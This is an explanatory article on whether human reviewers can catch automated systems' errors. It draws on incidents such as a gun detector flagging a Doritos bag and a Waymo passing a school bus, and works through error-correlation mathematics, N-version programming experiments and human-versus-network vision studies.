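# Human oversight of automated systems: handling unusual inputs and backing up against machine errors

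## What a person in the loop is expected to add

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person supervises it and can change what it does, or at least what is done with its output. Hospitals, courts, airlines and taxi companies all use some form of it, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems the Act classes as high-risk. A human in the loop makes or approves a decision before it takes effect, while a human on the loop watches the machine act by itself and can intervene. The technical argument for both is that the person will correct some of the machine's errors.

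On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, was waiting with friends for a ride home, holding an empty Doritos bag. Omnilert, software that searches images from the school district's 9,500 cameras for guns, flagged him. According to The Baltimore Banner's timeline, the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 the district's safety staff had looked at the images and cancelled it. The principal had received the alert by text message but missed the cancellation. At 7:17 she reported a possible gun to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct, and police arrived at 7:23. They handcuffed and searched Allen, who said a gun was pointed at him (Tsui and Sottile, *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*).

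Maryland's inspector general for education concluded that the position and angle of Allen's hand had triggered the alert, while the vendor blamed the lighting on the bag. In either case, the detector flagged something harmless that resembled a gun. The reviewers at Kenwood recognized the error within two minutes, but this made no difference to Allen. Reviewers routinely catch such errors, and fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 required a call to the police.

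### Two separate claims

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine reasons for involving a person, including dignity, accountability and the protection of jobs. Only two of the nine, correction and resilience (providing a backup when the machine breaks down), depend on the person judging or acting better than the machine in at least some cases.

People who give those two reasons usually hold one of two beliefs, and often conflate them. One is that people cope better than machines with unusual (or "out-of-distribution") inputs, meaning inputs unlike the data or conditions that engineers trained, tested or designed the machine for. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) report the hope that people are better at judging "single or unusual cases", and the critics' reply that evidence is missing that people and machines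 reliably make better decisions together. Crootof and colleagues give a medical example. A program that estimates the risk of a treatment may assume that the patient can have a blood transfusion. The estimate is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood, and a physician who knows the patient can adjust it.

The other belief is that people and machines make mistakes on different cases, so a human reviewer can catch some of the machine's errors even when the input is ordinary. This protection is called error redundancy. When Michigan's MIDAS system accused people of unemployment fraud without human involvement, a later audit found that 93% of its findings were wrong. Crootof and colleagues report that the figure was 44% where a human reviewer took part. Review seems to have greatly reduced errors, though the two groups of cases may have differed to begin with, and a process that gets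 44% of its accusations wrong is hardly a safeguard.

A person reviewing a machine's decision adds nothing if they make the same mistake as the machine. Seven weeks after the Kenwood incident, another gun detector, ZeroEyes, flagged a clarinet at a middle school in Seminole County, Florida. ZeroEyes sends footage to its own analysts, who are supposed to confirm an alert before anyone notifies the school or the police. TechSpot reported that this human check "apparently failed", and the school went into lockdown. According to the police report in News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025), the boy wore camouflage and held the instrument "in the position of a shouldered rifle", a pose that could easily mislead both a person and a detector looking at the same frame. Error correlation is the statistical measure of how strongly two judges' errors coincide.

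Either claim can be true without the other. In an invented example, a machine handles 1,000 cases, 20 of them unusual, and errs on 49 of the ordinary cases and 10 of the unusual ones.

- Suppose Anna errs on only 4 unusual cases, all among the machine's 10, but on exactly the same 49 ordinary cases as the machine. She is much better at the unusual, and she can correct just 6 of the machine's 59 errors.
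- Suppose Ben errs on 12 unusual cases, including all of the machine's 10, and on 49 ordinary cases that the machine gets right. He is worse than the machine at the unusual, and he could correct 49 of its 59 errors.

The correction opportunity (Ω) is the share of all cases on which the machine is wrong and the person is right. Here it is 0.6% for Anna and 4.9% for Ben. But Ben is also wrong on 51 cases that the machine gets right, an override risk (R) of 5.1%. If his verdict always stood, total errors would rise from 59 to 61. Ben's mistakes differ from the machine's, but this is useful only if somebody can tell when to believe him over the machine.

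The claims are not completely separate. Anyone who is more accurate than the machine on unusual inputs, as Anna is, must correctly handle some that the machine gets wrong. But if such inputs are rare, this gives little protection across the whole workload.

### Four roles

Human oversight can involve several different jobs. Some people approve each decision, as the ZeroEyes analysts do. Others watch a machine that is already acting and intervene if something looks wrong, like the safety driver in a self-driving test car. Others decide the cases that the machine hands over, usually because the software's confidence is low or the input looks unusual; engineers call this deferral. Finally, a person may have to take control of a system while it is operating, as a pilot does when the autopilot fails. This is called a takeover, and it requires the person to operate the system as well as judge what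 to do.

Deferral is perhaps the least familiar of these jobs. In Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi correctly stopped for a school bus whose red lights were flashing and whose stop arms were out. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. According to preliminary findings from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), also described in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed.

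Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, sort set-ups by how far the person's answers can change the machine's output. They borrow the "oracle machine" from the theory of computation: a program that pauses at certain points, writes down a question, and carries on with whatever answer comes from outside. Here the person is the oracle. A question counts as real only if different answers could lead to different outputs, and merely halting the machine does not count as an output. This yields three set-ups, which they illustrate with a route planner:

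- In *trivial monitoring* there are no real questions. The planner presents one route, and the driver takes it or ignores it.
- In *endpoint action* there is exactly one, and the answer to it is the result. The planner offers several routes and the driver picks.
- In *involved interaction* there are more than one, with no limit fixed in advance. The driver starts from "I want to visit my sibling", and the planner's questions may end in advice to take the train.

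These categories don't match the usual distinction between "in" and "on" the loop. An approver who can only say yes or no is doing trivial monitoring, just like a watcher with a stop button, even though the machine cannot proceed without the approver's consent. A single case deferred to a person, whose answer settles it, is an endpoint action. Chiodo and colleagues think involved interaction has the most potential for reliability, because the person sees intermediate steps and has more chances to correct them. They concede that it is also the most complicated to run and that many small exchanges can hide how little the person is changing.

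The scheme is less helpful for cases where a person must take over from the machine. Chiodo and colleagues class the safety driver of an Uber test car as a trivial monitor, although that driver could brake and steer. The number of seconds available mattered most in the Uber case, and computability theory does not account for that. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge the general difficulty that people do not behave like abstract oracles.

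### Kinds of unusual input

"Unusual" covers at least four situations, and a person brings something different to each.

A *shift in the data* means that the inputs as a whole have changed since the engineers built the machine. Suppose a hospital without a blood supply adopts the risk calculator described above. The program will misjudge every patient whose treatment might require a transfusion. No single file looks odd, so a reviewer who reads files one at a time may miss the problem unless she knows that the hospital has no blood supply. Comparing the program's predictions with patients' outcomes would probably expose the problem sooner.

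A *rare event* is an odd case among normal ones, such as the one patient who refuses blood in a hospital that has plenty. The intuition in favour of people is strongest here, because general knowledge can make up for missing training data. The Uber car that struck and killed a pedestrian in March 2018 lacked such knowledge. Its programmers had not provided for pedestrians who cross the road away from a marked crossing, and for 4.1 seconds the software classified her variously as "another vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Most people would have known to brake without having to classify her.

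Many rare events can also happen at once. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a December power cut that darkened nearly a third of San Francisco. The company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they occasionally ask a person for confirmation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and the backlog of requests caused delays that added to the congestion. The system was designed to handle each junction individually, but not so many at once. This is close to a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats both the main system and its backup, because the outage made the cars need help and also overwhelmed the people who were supposed to give it. Waymo's account is the company's own and gives no figure for the delays. The company says it is giving the cars more information about outages so that they can proceed "more decisively",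 which presumably means asking for confirmation less often.

A *faulty sensor or data feed*, such as a fogged lens or a thermometer stuck at yesterday's reading, gives the machine a false picture of an ordinary situation. A person can compensate only if they have another source of information. A driver can look through the windscreen, but a remote worker who sees only the fogged image has the same faulty information as the machine.

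In a *deliberate attack*, someone chooses the input so that the machine will misjudge it. An adversarial example is an input altered for this purpose, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice. A reviewer may then give the right answer without knowing about the attack. But attackers can also learn what fools the reviewer, so this advantage may not last.

### Five conditions for preventing an error

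Sterz and colleagues argue that human oversight is effective if and only if the person has causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control (which includes being able to stay attentive), and fitting intentions. These conditions describe the person doing the job. Tracing what has to happen for that person to prevent harm from a single machine error, whether it has already happened or is about to, gives a slightly different list that is easier to quantify.

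1. *Right answer.* The person must be able to judge correctly the very case that the machine gets wrong. The remote worker in the school-bus incident did not, even with a direct question and a live scene.

2. *Case received.* The error must come before the person. The San Francisco backlog is one way for this to fail. A quieter way is for the software to be wrong and register no doubt, in which case a system that defers only doubtful cases never sends the error to anyone.

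3. *Error noticed.* Someone who would have judged the case correctly alone may still accept the machine's output, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias. Long runs of false alarms can dull attention too. In April 2025 two men allegedly carried firearms into the Melbourne Cricket Ground past both AI scanners and a manual second check, and Chiodo and colleagues suggest that the staff may have been tired and have lost faith in a scanner that was nearly always wrong.

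4. *Time and skill to act.* The Uber software first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but gave its first warning with 0.2 seconds left, roughly a human reaction time. The driver, who had been looking down, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the collision. More time is no use without skill. When a conventional alarm detected the fire at Notre-Dame in April 2019, the employee on duty was in his third day on the job, the guard he sent climbed to the attic of the wrong building, and more than half an hour passed before anyone called the fire brigade.

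5. *Authority to prevail.* The person's decision must actually change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options" such as a stop button that does not work. At Kenwood the reviewers' cancellation was a genuine decision by the right people, but it did not stop the principal's report. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* adds a finding by the inspector general that the school district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved.

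All five depend on the person wanting to prevent the error, which Sterz and colleagues call "fitting intentions." Designers cannot guarantee this, but *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that more motivating and satisfying work would make it more likely.

All the conditions have to hold, so their probabilities multiply. The figures below are invented and fairly generous. Each is the chance that an error meets a condition, given that it has met all the conditions above it.

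| Condition | Chance | Errors still on course for correction, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.9 | 900 |
| Case received | 0.9 | 810 |
| Error noticed | 0.8 | 648 |
| Time and skill to act | 0.8 | 518 |
| Authority to prevail | 0.9 | 467 |

The catch rate, the share of the machine's errors that the person corrects, is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 47%. Over half the errors get through even though no condition fails more than one time in five. The catch rate can never exceed the smallest factor. If the chance of noticing drops from 0.8 to 0.3, the catch rate falls to about 17%, and making the other four conditions perfect would raise it only to 30%.

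The top row needs the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer catches, which is easy to confuse with the reviewer's accuracy on all cases. A reviewer who is right on 95% of all cases may catch a much smaller share of the machine's errors, since many of those will be cases that anybody would find hard. An emergency can also lengthen the queue, shorten the time to act and distract the reviewer all at once, so a catch rate measured on quiet days may overstate the protection available on the day of the power cut.

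## How much a second judge adds when errors coincide

The number of a machine's errors that a reviewer could correct depends on how often the machine and the reviewer each err and on how strongly their errors coincide.

Let p be the machine's error rate and q the person's, and suppose that the person judges every case without seeing the machine's output. Give each judge a score of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both are wrong, so its average is b, the probability that both err. Error correlation (φ) is the ordinary correlation coefficient of the two scores: their covariance, b − pq, divided by the product of their standard deviations, √(p(1−p)) and √(q(1−q)). Solving for b gives

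b = pq + φ√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

Suppose the machine errs on 5% of cases and the person on 10%. If their errors are uncorrelated, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of cases. The person could correct the other 4.5%, which is 90% of the machine's errors. If their errors are correlated, the share of cases where both are wrong rises by the correlation coefficient times √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 0.065. A correlation of 0.1 would therefore more than double that share, from 0.5% to about 1.15%.

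| φ | Cases that both get wrong | Machine errors that the person could correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 1.8% | 64% |
| 0.41 | 3.2% | 36% |
| 0.6 | 4.4% | 12% |
| about 0.69 | 5.0% | 0% |

The table stops at 0.69 because at that value the person shares all of the machine's errors. The value 0.41 comes from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which compared human raters with language models on safety-related tasks. It is only an illustration, and errors in radiology or driving may coincide more or less often.

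When the person's errors correlate with the machine's at φ = 0.41, the person is right on 90% of all cases but only 36% of the cases the machine gets wrong. Training that halved the person's overall error rate, with φ unchanged, would raise their accuracy on those cases to 56%. Removing the correlation instead would raise it from 36% to 90%, without changing their overall accuracy.

### What a perfect selector could gain

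The correction opportunity Ω, the share of cases where the machine is wrong and the person is right, is p − b. The override risk R, the share where the machine is right and the person is wrong, is q − b. In the example with φ = 0.41, Ω is 1.8% and R is 6.8%.

Suppose a perfect selector picks a right answer whenever at least one judge has given one. It fails only when both judges are wrong, so its error rate is b. The better judge alone has an error rate of min(p, q). The selector's gain over that judge is therefore the smaller of p − b and q − b, which is min(Ω, R). Here that is 1.8 percentage points.

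Anna and Ben, the invented reviewers from the previous section, show why both quantities matter. Anna was never wrong where the machine was right, so R is zero and a perfect selector could do no better than always choosing her answer. Ben was slightly less accurate than the machine, but a perfect selector could use his answers to cut the machine's 59 errors to 10.

Real organizations don't have a perfect selector, and many let the person's verdict stand. This corrects all the cases in Ω but adds errors in all the cases in R, so the error rate becomes p − Ω + R, which equals q, the person's own error rate. In the example, giving the person the last word doubles the error rate from 5% to 10%, even though the person could correct more than a third of the machine's mistakes.

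Disagreement alone is a poor reason to override the machine. On yes-or-no questions, the person and the machine disagree in 8.6% of cases. The machine is right in 79% of those disagreements, or 6.8% of all cases, and the person is right in the other 1.8%. Suppose a supervisor settles the disagreements and sides with the person in half of the cases where the person is right. Siding with the person in 13% of the cases where the machine is right would cancel the benefit.

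### Separately written programs that failed together

Software engineers have worried about correlated errors for decades because of N-version programming, first proposed in 1978. Several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on the same input, and a voter takes the majority output. If three versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and fail independently, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million. Writing a program several times was expensive, but according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), cheap code from language models has led people to experiment with many versions again.

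In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all worked from one specification, which the experimenters had revised after an earlier study exposed its ambiguities, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from every version. The experimenters then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already survived several million tests.

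The individual programs were very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. The test statistic that Knight and Leveson report implies that about 126 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

A program that rarely fails can still add little as a backup, as one pair of programs shows. Version 20, from California, failed on only 936 inputs in a million, but those included all 323 inputs on which version 8, from Virginia, failed. If the two had failed independently, we would expect fewer than one shared failure.

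The students had made the same mistakes even though, as far as anybody knows, they had not copied from each other. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. For instance, the specification required a test of whether three radar points lie on a straight line. A programmer can check this from the angle the points form, but the angle may be 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. That mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and all 37 were among the 231. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were "surprisingly similar".

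One objection is that the programmers were students, most with less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees, and that their programs were at most about 1,000 lines long. Knight and Leveson reply that the most experienced real-time programmer in the group also shared several faults with others. They concede that the result may not extend to other problems. Some supporters of N-version programming went further in their criticism. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing the work.

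A second version can still help, despite the coincident failures in the experiment. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that Knight and Leveson also worked out how every possible trio of their programs would have done by majority vote. The average trio was about ten times as reliable as the average single program, though some trios were considerably worse than some single programs. Littlewood and colleagues also describe a 1985 experiment with professional programmers, in which a second version masked about 70% of the first version's failures. That is a large benefit, but far smaller than two reliable programs would provide if their failures were independent.

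### Why difficulty makes errors coincide

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs written by separate teams will fail together even if the teams have no common influences, such as shared teachers or textbooks.

Their model starts from the difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), which is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Two programs written in isolation fail independently *on that input*, so the chance that both fail is θ(x)². To get the overall rate of joint failure, average this over all the inputs that the system will meet:

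E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is what we would expect if the programs failed independently. The second is the variance in difficulty, which is positive unless all inputs are equally hard. When difficulty varies, the programs fail together more often than they would if they failed independently, however carefully the teams are kept apart.

Littlewood and colleagues give a small example with five possible inputs. One accounts for 99% of use, and no program ever fails on it. The other four are rare, and the chance that a random program fails on them ranges from 10% to 70%. Overall, a random program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together about 0.003% of the time, but they actually do so 0.37% of the time, roughly 110 times as often. One failure is strong evidence that the input is hard, so once the first program has failed,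 the chance that the second fails on the same input rises from 0.58% to 64%.

The same reasoning applies to a radiologist checking a scan after a machine, if some scans are harder than others for both. Both may misread a blurred image, even if the radiologist has not seen the machine's result.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions produced by different methods, such as different programming languages or testing regimes. Each method now has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B. The two versions are still independent on any given input, so the rate of joint failure is

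E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike the variance, the covariance can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and both methods then fail on the same input less often than they would if their errors were independent. Littlewood and Miller show that this is possible in theory, but whether two particular methods achieve it has to be measured.

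Probably the best theoretical argument for error redundancy is that a person and a machine are about as different as two methods can be. How much redundancy reduces errors depends on which cases are hard for each of them. In a hypothetical office, a machine and a clerk both read handwritten forms, again with overall error rates of 5% and 10%.

- Suppose that 10% of the forms are smudged. The machine misreads 41% of these and 1% of the rest, while the clerk misreads 64% of these and 4% of the rest. Both are wrong on 2.7% of forms, so the clerk could correct 47% of the machine's errors.
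- Suppose instead that the machine's hard 10% are forms in an unfamiliar layout, and the clerk's hard 10% are long and tedious ones in a familiar layout. All the error rates stay the same. Both are now wrong on only 0.26% of forms, and the clerk could correct 95% of the machine's errors.

The clerk is equally accurate in both offices, and nobody could tell the offices apart from the overall error rates.

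Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture all this, because the chance of a shared error varies with the input. The same concern applies to φ. If a leaking roof in the first office smudged half the forms instead of a tenth, the machine's error rate would rise from 5% to 21%, and the share of its errors that the clerk could correct would fall from 47% to 37%. A value of φ measured before the leak would describe only the old mix of forms.

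The models also assume that neither judge sees the other's answer. A clerk who checks the machine's reading instead of making their own may be swayed by it, which would add to any correlation between their errors that comes from difficult inputs.

### When a mixed pair beats two of a kind

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) worked out when pairing a person with a machine is better than using two people or two machines, and tested the answer on pictures.

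The study used 1,200 photographs from 16 categories, such as bears, boats and ovens, and distorted each at four levels of noise to make 4,800 images. Each of 145 people classified 200 images and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks, each trained on the noisy pictures to four different degrees, classified the same images. A statistical model then combined the answers and confidence scores of any two judges into one answer.

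In the model, each judge gives every possible label a score, and the score of the right label tends to stand out. Call the amount by which it stands out, relative to the noise in the scores, the judge's skill: a_H for a person and a_M for a machine. The noise in two judges' scores is correlated, by ρ_HH for two people, ρ_MM for two machines and ρ_HM for a mixed pair. In a simplified form with equal noise for both kinds of judge, the accuracy of a pair rises with the quantity r:

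- two people: r_HH = a_H√(2/(1+ρ_HH))
- two machines: r_MM = a_M√(2/(1+ρ_MM))
- a mixed pair: r_HM = √((a_H² + a_M² − 2ρ_HM a_H a_M)/(1−ρ_HM²))

A person paired with a machine outperforms both two people and two machines if and only if r_HM is greater than both r_HH and r_MM. If person and machine are equally skilled, this means ρ_HM must be lower than both of the other correlations. It was lower, at around 0.4 in one set of results, compared with about 0.7 for two people and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two machines. These are correlations between underlying scores, so they are not comparable with φ, which is based only on whether answers are right or wrong.

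The judges must also be fairly similar in accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues found that the mixed pair was best only within a "relatively narrow band" of accuracy differences. They drew that band using correlations of 0.33 for the mixed pair, 0.62 for two people and 0.71 for two machines. Under the formulas, these values mean that the mixed pair is best when the machine's skill is between about 0.8 and 1.4 times the person's. AlexNet, the weakest network, was sometimes not accurate enough, and two people then did better than a person with AlexNet.

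A human-machine pair can beat each of its members working alone more easily than it can beat two people or two machines. The formula for r_HM implies that the best combination is better than its stronger member unless the weaker judge's skill is exactly ρ_HM times the stronger's. Below that level, however, the combination gains only by counting the weaker judge's answer as evidence against a label, which few workplaces would accept. In practice, then, the ratio of the weaker judge's skill to the stronger's must exceed ρ_HM. At a correlation of 0.33, a judge with half the skill of the other would still help.

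That is encouraging, but the conditions were favorable. The model estimated each judge's reliability from images with known answers and combined the judgments itself. Without the confidence scores and the correction for each judge's typical mistakes, the mixed pairs' accuracy on the noisiest images fell from 74.8% to 63.6%. A reviewer facing an unusual case usually has no such record of each judge's past performance.

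Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, analyse the harder case in which the decision maker knows how accurate people are and how often the AI agrees with them, but not how accurate the AI is. They ask when some rule for using the AI is guaranteed to help on average, for every level of AI accuracy the decision maker considers possible. If the errors of person and AI are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, such a rule exists as long as the AI is known to provide at least a little information. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee requires a more accurate AI or a less accurate person, in proportion to the correlation. In the paper's forecasting and social-science data, the errors of people and language models were positively correlated. Asking the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but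 did not reliably remove it.

### Stopping when either objects, or only when both do

So far every wrong answer has counted the same. In safety work, a miss (letting something dangerous through) and a false alarm (stopping something harmless) usually do very different amounts of harm. Two judges can reduce one type of error by accepting more of the other, without any selector.

If the system stops when *either* judge objects, it misses a danger only when both judges miss it, but it also stops for every false alarm from either judge. If it stops only when *both* object, it stops unnecessarily only when both judges raise a false alarm, but it misses any danger that either judge misses.

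Suppose that 100 of 10,000 cases are dangerous. The machine misses 5% of the dangerous cases and wrongly objects to 5% of the harmless ones. The person makes each kind of error at a rate of 10%. Let φ be 0.41 within each group.

| Rule | Dangers missed, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 5 | 495 |
| Person alone | 10 | 990 |
| Stop if either objects | 3 | 1,170 |
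| Stop only if both object | 12 | 315 |

Requiring both judges to object before stopping gives the fewest total errors because most cases are harmless, but it misses more than twice as many dangers as the machine alone. Stopping when either judge objects catches about two more dangers than the machine alone, but adds roughly 370 false alarms for each extra danger caught. That may be worthwhile for a nuclear reactor but intolerable for a school that has to call the police each time.

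Lower error correlation now has a drawback too. If the errors were uncorrelated, stopping whenever either judge objects would miss only 0.5 dangers on average, but false alarms would rise from 1,170 to about 1,436 because the two judges would more often raise them on different cases.

Engineers tend to let either judge stop the system when stopping is safe. Littlewood and colleagues describe a reactor protection system with two separate channels, each able to order a shutdown on its own. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red if its two programs disagreed. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the flaps and slats on the wings, and a large enough disagreement disconnected the system, but the aircraft could still land safely using backup procedures. Eckhardt and Lee assume instead that critical software has no safe state to return to, so detecting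 a disagreement does not prevent the failure.

People who confirm a machine's alerts work under the rule that requires both judges to object. The ZeroEyes analysts, for example, can reduce false alarms, but however good they are at spotting guns, they cannot catch one that the software failed to flag, because they never receive the image. To catch such misses, somebody would also have to look at footage that the software had passed as harmless, which in a district the size of Baltimore County would mean watching thousands of cameras.

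## Where human and machine errors differ: unusual and adversarial inputs

The clerk in the invented office was a good backup only if the clerk and the machine misread mostly different forms. Vision scientists have tested whether people and machines make different errors by showing the same distorted pictures to people and to image-recognition networks. The people never saw the networks' answers, so the results show how many errors a reviewer could correct at best.

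### How to measure shared errors

Two judges who are each right on 95% of cases will both be right on at least 90% of them, even if they never make the same mistake. We therefore learn very little from raw agreement. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) proposed error consistency, a measure that discounts the agreement expected by chance. It applies Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare two people's ratings, to whether each answer is right or wrong.

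Let a₁ and a₂ be the two judges' accuracies. If their errors are unrelated, the share of cases on which both are right or both are wrong should be

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

If the share actually observed is c_obs, error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

κ equals 1 if the judges fail on exactly the same cases and 0 if their errors coincide as often as chance predicts. In the example of two judges who are each 95% accurate and share no mistakes, the agreement expected by chance (c_exp) is 0.905 and the observed agreement (c_obs) is 0.90, so κ is about −0.05.

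Error consistency, κ, is closely related to the error correlation φ. If two judges have error rates p and q, and b is the share of cases that both get wrong, then κ = 2(b − pq)/(p + q − 2pq). The two measures are equal when the judges are equally accurate. Otherwise κ is closer to zero, and if their accuracy differs greatly, its maximum possible value is low.

### Distorted photographs

The 2020 study used the answers that ten people and 16 standard image networks gave to three kinds of altered picture, which were line drawings, black silhouettes, and "cue conflict" images that combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. On ordinary photographs, people and networks are both about 96% accurate. On the line drawings, the ten people averaged 87%, while ResNet-50,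 a widely used network, scored 14%. On the cue-conflict images, people averaged 78% and ResNet-50 scored 18% when the shape counts as the right answer.

Error consistency (κ) on the cue-conflict images was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks very likely use different strategies. They may be right, but the low κ is weaker evidence for this than it looks. With accuracies of 78% for the person and 18% for ResNet-50, κ could not have exceeded about 0.12 even if ResNet-50 had failed on every picture the person failed on. The more important figure for oversight is the person's accuracy on the pictures ResNet-50 got wrong, which would have been roughly 75%, only slightly below their accuracy on all the pictures. In 2020 people were good at correcting these networks on unusual pictures mainly because they recognized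 such pictures much more accurately, and an organization in that position would hardly need the network.

By 2021, the best networks matched or beat people on most of the 17 sets of altered images tested in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021). The sets included sketches, blurred and rotated pictures, low-contrast images and several kinds of visual noise. The study compared 52 networks with 90 people, who gave 85,120 answers in total. The main reason for the networks' improvement was more training data. Standard networks had learned from about a million images, and the strongest ones from between 14 million and 940 million.

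The networks that had caught up with people in accuracy still made different errors. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how useful this difference is to an overseer. The table assumes a person who is right on 72% of the altered images, slightly below the 73.3% of a network that, according to the study, had overtaken people. The CLIP network learned from 400 million captioned images, and the Noisy Student network learned from 300 million images.

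| Network | Accuracy | Error consistency with people | Network wrong, person right (Ω) | Network right, person wrong (R) | Network's errors that the person gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56% | 0.21 | 27% | 11% | 61% |
| CLIP | 71% | 0.28 | 15% | 14% | 52% |
| Noisy Student | 83% | 0.17 | 9% | 20% | 54% |

The person is right on more than half of each network's errors, so the potential for error redundancy remains. But if the person always overruled the network, Noisy Student's error rate would rise from 17% to 28%. Choosing the right answer whenever either the person or the network had it would lower the rate to about 8%. These estimates come from averages over 17 quite different sets of images, and the figures for any one kind of distortion could be very different.

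The average also combines two patterns. On five of the sets (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images), people were still more robust than the networks, and the more accurate a network was, the more its errors resembled people's. On the other twelve, where networks had overtaken people, more accurate networks did not make more human-like errors. This is slightly bad news for using people as a backup, because where people had a clear advantage, the networks that were catching up were also starting to fail on the same pictures as people.

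These experiments probably understate what a reviewer can do, because people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a pattern that cut off further visual processing. The experimenters wanted a fair comparison with networks that process an image in a single pass. Geirhos and colleagues note that people might do better with more time. A reviewer at a desk usually has more time, and so do some drivers.

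### Where the comparison stands now

Blur and noise are no longer unusual for a network trained on images from the web, because many of those images are blurred or noisy. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore designed six distortions that would hardly ever appear in a network's training images. One replaces the parts of a photograph with small pictures of a similar colour, and another replaces them with bent vertical line segments. The 19 participants gave 11,400 answers and had 2.5 seconds to look at each image, much longer than in the earlier studies.

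The best networks matched the best people on three of the distortions and did much better on the other three, which were stickers covering the object, geometric shapes covering the object, and a checkerboard pattern of varying brightness. People still beat every network on the strongest version of the vertical lines. Error consistency between people and networks ranged from 0 to 0.4, similar to the range for older networks. Li and colleagues call the change in accuracy a "paradigm shift" from people outperforming models to models outperforming people.

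That is a fair description of the best network for each distortion, but Li and colleagues picked that network from 58 after seeing the results. An organization has to choose before it knows which distortion is coming. One large network in the study was right on 88.2% of the checkerboard images but only 24.6% of the sticker images, which rose to 67.4% after further training on distorted examples. Engineers can often remove such a weakness once they know about it, so any lasting human advantage has to come from distortions nobody anticipated.

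A reviewer therefore also cannot tell by looking which inputs are unusual for the machine. A very grainy photograph may be routine for it, while a picture with a few stickers on it may be unusual.

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the human answers from 2021, sorting the distortions by how much they lowered people's accuracy. When the distortion was moderate, people tended to fail on the same pictures and often chose the same wrong category. When it was severe, their errors varied more from person to person, so a second person should add more protection there than on moderately difficult pictures. CLIP and BLIP, two models that learn from images and text together, erred most like people at both levels of difficulty, but no model agreed with people nearly as closely as two people agreed with each other.

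CLIP and BLIP are several years old, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the chatbots that Li and colleagues tested, also have successors. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) reports that older captioning systems described one set of pictures worse than even the lowest-ranked human descriptions, while newer multimodal models described it much as people do. The best available models now see at least as well as people under many kinds of distortion, though in 2020 it was reasonable to believe that people saw better whenever a picture was odd.

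All of this concerns recognizing objects in pictures, where the distortions never change the right answer, so a dog with a sticker on it is still a dog. The patient who refuses blood is unusual in another way, because the reviewer needs to know something about the world that the program left out. We can learn little about that sort of case from laboratory tests of distorted images.

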